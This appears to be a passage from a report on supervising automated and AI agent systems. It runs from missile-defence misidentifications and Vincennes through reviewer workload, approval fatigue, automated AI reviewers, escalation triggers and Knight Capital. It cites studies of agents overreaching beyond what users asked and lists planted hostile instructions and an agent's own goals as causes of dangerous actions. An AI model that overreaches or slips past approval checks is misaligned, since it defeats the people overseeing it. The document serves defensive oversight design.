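| The computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification | Separate settings for IFF queries, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
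| The computer picks out threats and the crew fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| The computer fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

The Navy uses "doctrines" to mean the Aegis settings, which are instructions to the computer rather than an organisation's wider rules. Sailors can activate the identification settings one by one and confine automatic IFF queries to a particular area. Auto-Special fires only at threats that meet preset parameters. The captain is responsible for which settings are active, and can let the computer do more in open water under missile attack than in a strait full of airliners. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where a crew can influence the computer's decisions.

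The Navy's staffing and training also encourage more human judgment. Several qualified officers and sailors work on identifying an aircraft, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Patriot battery relied on two people in a van. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may not be working and tells the crew to have as many air units as possible look at an unidentified contact. It also makes the crew responsible for the result, whereas Army crews had learned to trust the system without question.

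However, under the same manual, the crew must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. In an emergency, the Navy's rule therefore came close to the reasoning that led to the Tornado's destruction. Aegis crews also face different threats and traffic, so comparing their accident record directly with Patriot's cannot show which doctrine is safer.

### The USS Vincennes

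On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

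Rogers himself decided to fire, about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less time. His equipment was also providing the right information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the official investigation by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the crew had misread the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. According to other accounts, it supplied only accurate flight data, which a person still had to interpret.

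Fogarty's report pointed to stress, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed. The crew's expectation of an attack also contributed. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The official investigations described "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously misread evidence that doesn't fit the event they expect.

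Crowe also said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Lacking proof that the aircraft was harmless, Rogers fired. If he had instead required proof that it was hostile, he might have decided differently on the same data, though his ship would have been at greater risk if the aircraft had been a fighter.

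The display made the misreading more likely. It showed altitude but not whether altitude was rising or falling, so during a battle operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, told Ding that he had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator.

A second display problem may have added to the confusion. In one reconstruction, Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a plane that really was descending. Another explanation is that the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude. Either way, a person made the final decision but based it on a wrong report.

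After the investigation, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Was the cause training or software?

Hawley and the British inquiry put much of the blame for the Patriot incidents on training and doctrine. Ding argues that the main cause came earlier, in the way the Pentagon bought software. It used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. By then, a confusing display or an unreliable classifier is too expensive to change, so operators have to work around it.

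His best evidence is that people had found some of the faults beforehand. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training. Congressional auditors examining Aegis found that crews in sea trials could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. The auditors had finished interviewing officials four months before the Vincennes incident.

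Ding concludes that even more experienced Patriot crews probably could not have reduced the risk much, since unreliable IFF left them too little time and information. This conclusion seems too strong for the Tornado. The British inquiry thought a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft, and a crew that had practised with false alarms would have had more reason to wait. Ding's argument fits the F/A-18 better, because the radars created a track for a missile that did not exist. But that launch also depended on a procedure commanders had improvised in a few days and could have tested without changing any software.

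Ding's choice of cases is another weakness. Three are accidents, and the fourth is a success, the airlift-planning software that the Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Developers had built it with constant feedback from users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. The example is encouraging, but it covers a single operation and a program that does not fire missiles. To show that the waterfall process raises accident rates, Ding would also need to count the waterfall-built systems that worked safely.

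A recent Aegis accident also had both kinds of cause. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. But Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF had repeatedly failed in the preceding weeks and that the data link to the fighters had degraded. The strike group had left the IFF failures largely unaddressed. The ship and its carrier had also been apart for nearly 60% of their time under way.

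The two explanations are compatible, and Hawley's own account begins with design decisions made years before the war. The Patriot computer misidentified the Tornado because its software was poor, and the crew believed it partly because they were poorly trained. For a deployer, the main difference is who can act. Usually only the supplier can fix the classifier, but the deployer can tell its staff about known faults today and give the system less authority until the supplier fixes them.

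### A rule for choosing the role

The supervisor's role should depend on the time available, the system's error rate and the crew's skill, all measured under the conditions in which the system will be used.

The relevant time is how long a trained person needs to check a proposal against information the system has not already used. If that takes two minutes and the decision must come within one, approval is a formality. The error rate must account for how rare real cases are, as in the Patriot calculation. The deployer can measure skill by mixing known false cases into exercises and counting how many the crew rejects. It should also count the good proposals the crew rejects, because a crew that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly.

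The number of wrong actions that remain is the number of wrong proposals multiplied by the share the crew misses. Until a crew has been tested, the deployer should assume that it will miss all of them, which is Hawley's finding expressed as a number. It can then choose a role:

- The supervisor approves each action if there is time for a real check and tests show that the crew catches enough errors to make the rest tolerable.
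- The supervisor watches and interrupts if approval would take too long, the system's errors are tolerable even when the crew misses most of them, and a stop takes effect before the harm does.
- The supervisor reviews actions afterwards only if staff can undo them and the errors made in the meantime are tolerable.
- If none of these roles leaves a tolerable number of errors, the system should not have that authority in those conditions.

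By this rule, neither approval nor monitoring was safe for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had a minute at most, no direct link to headquarters and little practice with false alarms. Its commanders could have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was likely to have, or required outside confirmation before firing in self-defence. Either step would have put the battery at some extra risk from a real missile, but with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, that risk was probably worth taking. In a mass missile attack it might not be, so the supervisor's role has to be able to change with conditions.

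The invented electricity company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its authority table lets an agent disconnect one billing server that seems to be under attack and then alert the shift manager. The 12 agents make 2,592 routine checks a day in total. If one check in 1,000 wrongly suggests an attack, there would be about 950 false alarms a year. With four real attacks a year, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

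A shift manager who had to approve each disconnection would soon learn to refuse, and might refuse during a real attack. Letting the agent act first is reasonable because staff can reconnect the server, but two or three needless interruptions a day are too many. The hypothetical company should require a second sign of attack, from a source other than the log that raised the alarm, before the agent acts.

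## Checking that supervisors have enough time and attention

A person who can judge one proposal well may be unable to judge sixty an hour, so a deployer has to calculate the total workload before assigning reviewers. The invented electricity company's 12 agents each send 5 approval requests an hour. Suppose a trained technician needs 4 minutes per request to read the proposed change, inspect the server with a tool the agent does not control, and decide whether to approve it. The requests then create 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 minutes of work an hour, which would occupy four reviewers without a break.

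The company has one shift manager. To answer every request, the manager would have to spend a minute or less on each and neglect everything else. The problem might go unnoticed, because the log would show that every request was answered on time.

Four reviewers would have no slack for a busy spell or a difficult case. If the company wants its reviewers to be busy at most 70% of the time, it needs 4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7 reviewers, which rounds up to six. Keeping six people on duty around the clock takes 1,008 hours a week. If each employee is available for 35 hours a week after leave and training, the company needs 29 employees to review the requests of 12 agents.

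The staffing estimate assumes that each review takes 4 minutes. At 6 minutes, the company would need nine reviewers on duty instead of six, so it should time some careful reviews by staff who know the servers. It should also count requests hour by hour, because an average of 60 an hour can include a quiet night and an evening with 120 an hour.

### Why queues grow sharply near full load

Requests arrive at uneven intervals. Reviewers cannot save idle time from a lull for the next rush. After a rush, they can work through the backlog only with their spare capacity, and near full load they have almost none.

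In a standard queueing model with a single reviewer, the average wait is the review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). With 4-minute reviews, the wait is about 9 minutes at 70% load, 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%. The wait grows without limit as the reviewer's spare capacity, 1 − load, approaches zero.

Six reviewers sharing one queue do much better, because a request waits only when all six are busy. The average wait is then the chance of finding everyone busy, multiplied by the review time and divided by the number of reviewers to spare. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out that chance for telephone exchanges about a century ago. Applying his formula to the invented company, with six reviewers and a growing number of agents, gives these results:

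| Agents | Reviewers' worth of work | Load | Chance that all six are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.0 | 67% | 28% | 0.6 minutes |
| 14 | 4.7 | 78% | 47% | 1.4 minutes |
| 16 | 5.3 | 89% | 71% | 4.3 minutes |
| 17 | 5.7 | 94% | 85% | 10 minutes |
| 18 | 6.0 | 100% | approaches 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 12 agents to 17 increases the work by 42% but makes the average wait 18 times as long. Backlogs also take longer to clear. Suppose 20 extra requests arrive at once, which is 80 minutes of work. With 12 agents, the company has two reviewers to spare and clears the backlog in about 40 minutes. With 17, it has only a third of a reviewer to spare and needs four hours.

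The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. The company's agents all run the same model on the same network, so one fault could make several send requests at once, and the real waits would probably be longer. Reviewers might also check requests less carefully when the queue is long. This would shorten the waits but let more errors through, so the company should track how long reviews take as well as how long requests wait.

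### What a reviewer needs besides time

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, list four conditions for effective oversight. Supervisors need to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a failure causes harm. They note that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They also warn that if these conditions aren't met, the supervisor may serve mainly to take the blame.

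An approval request can fail the second condition by itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Because the study covers only reported problems, it does not show how often approval works. It does suggest an easy test, which is to show reviewers some requests and ask what approving each one would change. At the invented company, the request should name the server, give the old and new settings, and explain how to change them back.

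### What users of coding agents do

Most figures on approval come from programmers, who were among the first to supervise agents all day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at people who signed up for Claude Code, its programming agent, after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

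Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers the same result but stresses that even experienced users don't interrupt the agent in more than 90% of turns.

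Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, from customers who build their own agents on its models. A person had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are likely the hardest to review. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

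The study is large, but it covers only one company's models, and its Claude Code data come mostly from software work, where people can test the result before using it. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked. People who distrusted the product may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

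Users can also interrupt an agent without having caught a mistake. In Anthropic's breakdown, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A single turn can contain many actions, so if experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they may interrupt more turns without stopping a larger share of its actions.

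Independent data partly support this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and objected to or corrected the agent's work in 45.7%. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code often stops to ask for clarification, but the agents in *SWE-chat* rarely did. This is odd because about 69% of the *SWE-chat* data also comes from Claude Code. The developers who volunteered may work differently, or the two teams may have counted questions differently.

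The Stanford data also show why acceptance is a poor measure of quality. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, and 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Yet the code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. Developers may have kept more of that code because it was better in other respects, or because they checked it less closely.

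### Why a 93% acceptance rate proves little

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and links frequent prompts to "approval fatigue". The high acceptance rate could mean that people have stopped reading the prompts or that most requests are fine.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 50 and accept the other 95%. A reviewer who refused 7% of requests at random, without reading them, would accept 93% and catch only three or four of the bad ones. Their acceptance rates are almost the same, but their detection rates are 100% and 7%.

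The approval rate becomes informative once someone knows how many requests are bad. At the invented company, about 14 of the 48 settings changes proposed each hour would not work. Even if all 12 hourly deletion requests were sound, a perfect reviewer would accept only 46 of the 60 requests, or 77%. A reviewer who accepted 93% would refuse about four requests and let at least ten bad changes through.

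Some companies now pass part of the approval work to a second AI model. Anthropic tested its version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for, and the second model missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to catch. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic mode interrupt the user at least once. This figure measures convenience, since a system that approved everything would interrupt even fewer chats.

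A miss rate of 17% is clearly better than no review, but a careful person might miss less. Anthropic cautions against replacing careful human review with the second model for high-stakes infrastructure, which seems to include an electricity network.

### Whether experience makes supervisors better or worse

Anthropic interprets its usage data as showing that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but its argument is reasonable because, as the workload calculation shows, approving every action quickly becomes impossible.

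In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and follows events less closely, but still has to take over when the machine fails, usually in the hardest cases. A programmer who no longer writes code gradually becomes a worse judge of it. Patriot crews went through a similar change as they moved from operating the weapon to supervising its computer.

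They add that the damage could also affect the agents, because developers often train models on human approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they present it as a potential problem and do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the usual reply that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that is still running. The difference is real, but their evidence on lost skill is not strong enough to support the argument. The paper contains no new data, and some of the studies it cites concern activities other than supervision. One early study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model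 to write essays. Bainbridge's argument, based on industrial automation, is more relevant.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Many described adjusting their scrutiny to the risk of an action, as Anthropic would expect. But trust and time pressure also affected how closely they looked, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. The findings rely on self-reports, and people who have stopped paying attention may not know it.

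None of these studies measured whether the detection rate rises or falls with experience, which is what matters. A study that did would follow the same supervisors for several months, mix known errors into their work, and randomly assign some to approve each action and others to watch and interrupt. It would also test how well they could do the job without an agent. If Anthropic is right, experienced supervisors should catch at least as many harmful actions as new ones while approving fewer steps. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, detection should decline over the months, but less among people who still do some of the work by hand.

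Until someone runs such a study, a deployer should plan for its supervisors to get worse. Planning for a decline that doesn't happen leads to some unnecessary practice, but a deployer that wrongly assumes its supervisors are improving may discover the mistake during an emergency.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias can affect people who are neither tired nor out of practice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in an imagined military setting, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

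The participants were members of the public, not trained crews, and no lives were at stake. The researchers also could not randomly assign levels of knowledge, so another factor correlated with knowledge may explain part of the curve. Still, the result suggests that a short introductory course, such as an hour's demonstration, might move a sceptical technician to the point where people trust a system most while understanding it least.

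Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to agent supervision. Each of the 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third wrote rules in advance that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

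The group with standing rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action. Its members chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

Yan's figures imply that this group let through about 60% of the overreach, and that the people asked to approve each action let through roughly 40%. The second result is also poor, given that those people had only 18 decisions to make in a short session with no queue. Real users might take more care with their own money and files, but they would also face far more than 18 requests.

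More human involvement can make an accident more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch closely. The flight computer and TCAS each have a single narrow job, unlike most AI agents.

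### Review times in AI-assisted targeting

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources said that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, but often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

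The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the army does not appear to have published records of its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 would be wrong. Confirming that someone is male would catch very few of those errors, because it has almost no bearing on whether he is a militant. An officer who spent ten minutes on the same check would hardly do better. If the army's account is accurate, the important facts are how long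 the independent examinations took and how many names the analysts rejected.

Even less is known about review in the US strikes on Iran in 2026. The Pentagon's general assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions does not specify how many proposed targets each officer handled, how long the checks took, what information the officers used or how many proposals they rejected. No official figures on these points appear to be public. Without them, there is no sound basis for judging whether the reviews were careful or a formality.

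### What the remedies cost

A deployer whose supervisors have too much to do can reduce the number of requests, group them, rotate or add staff, or give the system less authority. For the invented company, with its 4-minute reviews and 70% target, some of these options would change the staffing as follows:

| Change | Review work per hour | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 minutes | 6 |
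| Group requests in fives, at 10 minutes a group | 120 minutes | 3 |
| Take each reviewer off review for a quarter of every hour | 240 minutes | 8 |
| Halve the number of settings changes that agents may propose | 144 minutes | 4 |

Cutting the number of requests saves supervisors the most time. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage it can do. A similar cut would leave the electricity company with about ten requests an hour, which one reviewer could handle. But a sandbox protects only what its owner has configured correctly, and an agent has to leave it to repair a live server. Letting users choose "always allow" is easier, but it widens the agent's authority without anyone reviewing the authority table. Yan's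 standing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they let more overreach through and did not reliably save time.

Sending reviewers fewer requests can still be safer if those requests include most of the harmful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome worse. Suppose 20 of the 1,440 requests that the invented company's agents make each day would do serious harm. If tired reviewers see all 1,440 and catch half of the harmful ones, they stop 10. If a filter passes on only 300 requests, including 16 of the harmful ones, and less tired reviewers catch 90% of those 16, they stop about 14. But if the filter passed on only 11 of the harmful requests, the reviewers would stop about 10, no more than before. Both detection rates are assumptions, and the paper's results come from a model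 rather than from tests on people.

Grouping requests lets a reviewer see related changes together, which can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. But it delays review, because each agent sends a request every 12 minutes and the first of five would wait 48 minutes for the others. The reviewer may also miss one bad change among four good ones. A reviewer can go further and approve a whole plan at once, but the agent may depart from it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

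Rotation addresses fatigue and lost skill, which the other measures mostly don't. It requires extra staff and more handovers, at which the next reviewer has to learn what the agents have been doing. If the company also had its 29 reviewers spend one shift in five repairing servers by hand, it would need 36 reviewers. That practice would produce some useful repairs, which would partly offset the extra staffing.

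Hiring 29 skilled reviewers may cost more than the agents save, and training them takes months. If a company cannot afford enough reviewers, the agents may not be worth using for this work. Adding a second reviewer to each request is less effective than it seems if each expects the other to do the careful reading.

Narrowing the agents' authority is the only one of these measures that a manager can introduce the same day without hiring anyone or building a filter. Technicians would have to make some changes themselves, and some repairs would take longer, but this is still the best place to start for the invented company, which already had reason to cut back on settings changes. The company should also stop the agents from proposing non-urgent changes at night unless it has night reviewers. Otherwise 480 requests would build up over an eight-hour night, and the morning shift would begin with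 32 hours of work.

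## Setting the conditions for escalating a decision or stopping the system

Reviewers see only the requests that agents send them. Reading these one at a time, they could easily miss that restarts have begun to fail across the network, or that a storm has made a routine repair risky. Organisations cover such situations with triggers, which are observable conditions, written down beforehand, under which staff must escalate a decision or stop the system.

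### What a trigger has to contain

A usable trigger specifies what to measure, what level counts, who must act, within how many minutes, and what happens if that person does not answer. "Escalate serious problems promptly" is too vague, because two sensible people could disagree about what is serious and how long "promptly" allows. For example, a usable trigger could say that if a restart fails twice on the same server, the technician on duty takes over the repair within 10 minutes. If the technician does not respond, the agent leaves the server on its backup and the alarm goes to the shift manager.

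Whoever writes an escalation rule can easily forget to specify what the agent should do if nobody answers, because they tend to assume a colleague will be available. Without that instruction, the agent may wait forever or go ahead, depending on how somebody happened to program it.

Triggers can watch four different things:

- The action. An agent tries to delete more than 100 files, or to use a computer it must never touch. These triggers come straight from the authority table, but they look at one action at a time.
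- The system's behaviour. Its failure rate rises, or it keeps trying after a refusal. Such triggers can catch a system whose individual actions all look acceptable.
- Its uncertainty. Two instruments disagree, or the system reaches a different diagnosis each time it looks at the same fault.
- The surroundings. Something changes outside the system, which may itself be working perfectly.

US nuclear plants provide an example of the last kind. If the regulator passes on a confirmed warning of a possible attack by a large aircraft less than 30 minutes away, the plant declares an emergency, even if every gauge in the control room reads normally.

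### How US nuclear plants classify an emergency

*Emergency Action Levels*, a training chapter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out four classes of emergency, from least to most severe: the Notification of Unusual Event, the Alert, the Site Area Emergency and the General Emergency. Each plant has its own list of triggers, called emergency action levels, that determine an event's class. NEI (2012), guidance from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, defines an emergency action level as a "pre-determined, site-specific, observable threshold".

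Many of the triggers concern the three barriers that contain radioactive material: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. Others depend on how the radiation dose that people outside the site might receive compares with the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* uses electrical power to illustrate how an event moves up through the classes. The table combines that example with NEI's criteria. Any one condition in a row can be enough.

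| Class | Barriers | Possible dose at or beyond the site boundary | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Early sign of a worse problem | None that needs a response off the site | Grid power lost for more than 15 minutes |
| Alert | Cladding or cooling system lost or threatened | Above 1% of the guideline | Only one backup source left |
| Site Area Emergency | Any two lost or threatened | Above 10% of the guideline | The last backup source also lost |
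| General Emergency | Two lost and the third lost or threatened | Above the guideline | Long loss of all grid and backup power |

NEI puts the loss of all alternating-current power to a hot reactor for more than 15 minutes in the third class because risk studies found that long blackouts contribute heavily to the chance of core damage. The fuel may still be undamaged at that point, but NEI wants an early declaration to give state and local officials as much time as possible to protect people.

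Plant staff have 15 minutes to classify an event and declare an emergency, counted from the first indications rather than from when they are certain. They then have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county authorities, and must tell the NRC as soon as possible, within an hour of the declaration. The plant calls the local authorities directly because they are the ones who can shelter or evacuate people. Initially the shift manager makes the declaration, so staff don't have to find an executive first, even at night. Support centres take over classification once they have enough staff.

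A declaration also triggers actions agreed on in advance. An Alert brings in emergency staff in case matters get worse, and a Site Area Emergency sends out radiation monitoring teams. In a General Emergency the plant must recommend whether people nearby should shelter or leave, though local governments make the decision.

NEI warns against choosing the higher class whenever there is doubt, since evacuations can hurt people too. Dozens of hospital patients died in the evacuation around Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Triggers for AI agents usually do less harm, but when an agent stops too often, repairs are left undone and staff learn to ignore its alarms.

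The 15-minute limits suit reactors and should not be copied without thought, because the invented electricity company's 12 agents would take 60 actions in that time. The American limits may also change. In July, NRC (2026) proposed making "performance-based" emergency planning available to every type of reactor, though it did not mention the time limits in its announcement.

### Acting before knowing the cause

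Classifying an emergency is separate from controlling the reactor. To control it, operators follow emergency operating procedures, which changed after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

The accident began when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Because of the reading on one gauge, the operators also thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

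At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, most reactor emergency procedures were each written for a particular accident, such as a broken pipe, so a crew had to work out which accident they were having before they could choose the right instructions. The Three Mile Island crew diagnosed theirs wrongly, and their actions made it worse.

The NRC then required better procedures, and plant owners wrote new ones based on symptoms. The crew checks a short list of safety functions in a fixed order, including whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether water is cooling the core, and whether heat is leaving the system. If one of these is failing, the crew restores it first and looks for the cause afterwards. At Three Mile Island, temperature and pressure readings indicated that the cooling water was starting to boil. With a procedure based on those readings, the crew would probably have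 kept the emergency cooling on, whatever they believed about the valve.

A response chosen by symptom can be cruder than the best treatment for a known fault, so crews still try to find the cause. NEI also combines symptom-based triggers with event-based ones, which cover events that are obvious when they happen, such as earthquakes.

The symptom approach suits AI agents well because the cause of their behaviour is often hard to establish. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow hostile instructions planted in something it has read, or pursue a goal of its own. Telling these apart might take days, but Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. "Stop the agent if it contacts an address that is not on the list" is therefore a better trigger than "stop the agent if an attacker has taken control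 of it", because operators can apply it without knowing the cause.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how one of the firm's automated systems ran out of control. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

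The system, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check.

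From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, before the error did any damage, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff had nearly an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30, but no rule made anyone responsible for responding to the messages. The same problem reappeared in 2026, when warnings about OpenAI's agents were missed.

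When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders for shares that Knight's customers had already received. The server received no signal that the customers' orders were complete, so it did not stop. Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up. But their monitoring screen raised no alarms, lagged in heavy trading and did not show account limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, which was not linked to any control that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at an even pace, the account would have passed its limit in under a second.

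Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no instructions for staff in a serious incident. Its technology team therefore looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old Power Peg function then ran on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

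Stopping the orders took about 45 minutes. By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what SEC (2013) described as the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

The SEC's order points out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented this. That would have been the cheapest remedy, but it guards against only one kind of mistake. Automatically halting the system when a symptom appeared would have covered many more. SMARS was sending orders for far more shares than customers had requested, and a program could have compared the two numbers and stopped it without anyone knowing why they differed. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies that lost too much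 money.

An earlier accident had also given Knight a reason to check its other systems for missing limits. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Halts for a whole market

American stock exchanges introduced simple triggers for halting the whole market after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies after 3:25 in the afternoon. If the fall reaches 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

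These halts have most of what Knight lacked. The trigger level is public, the halt is automatic and lasts a fixed time, and nobody has to decide why prices are falling. But a market-wide halt would not have saved Knight, because the index barely moved that day. A trigger based on the total can easily miss a disaster in one part, so a deployer with many agents needs limits on each agent as well as on the group.

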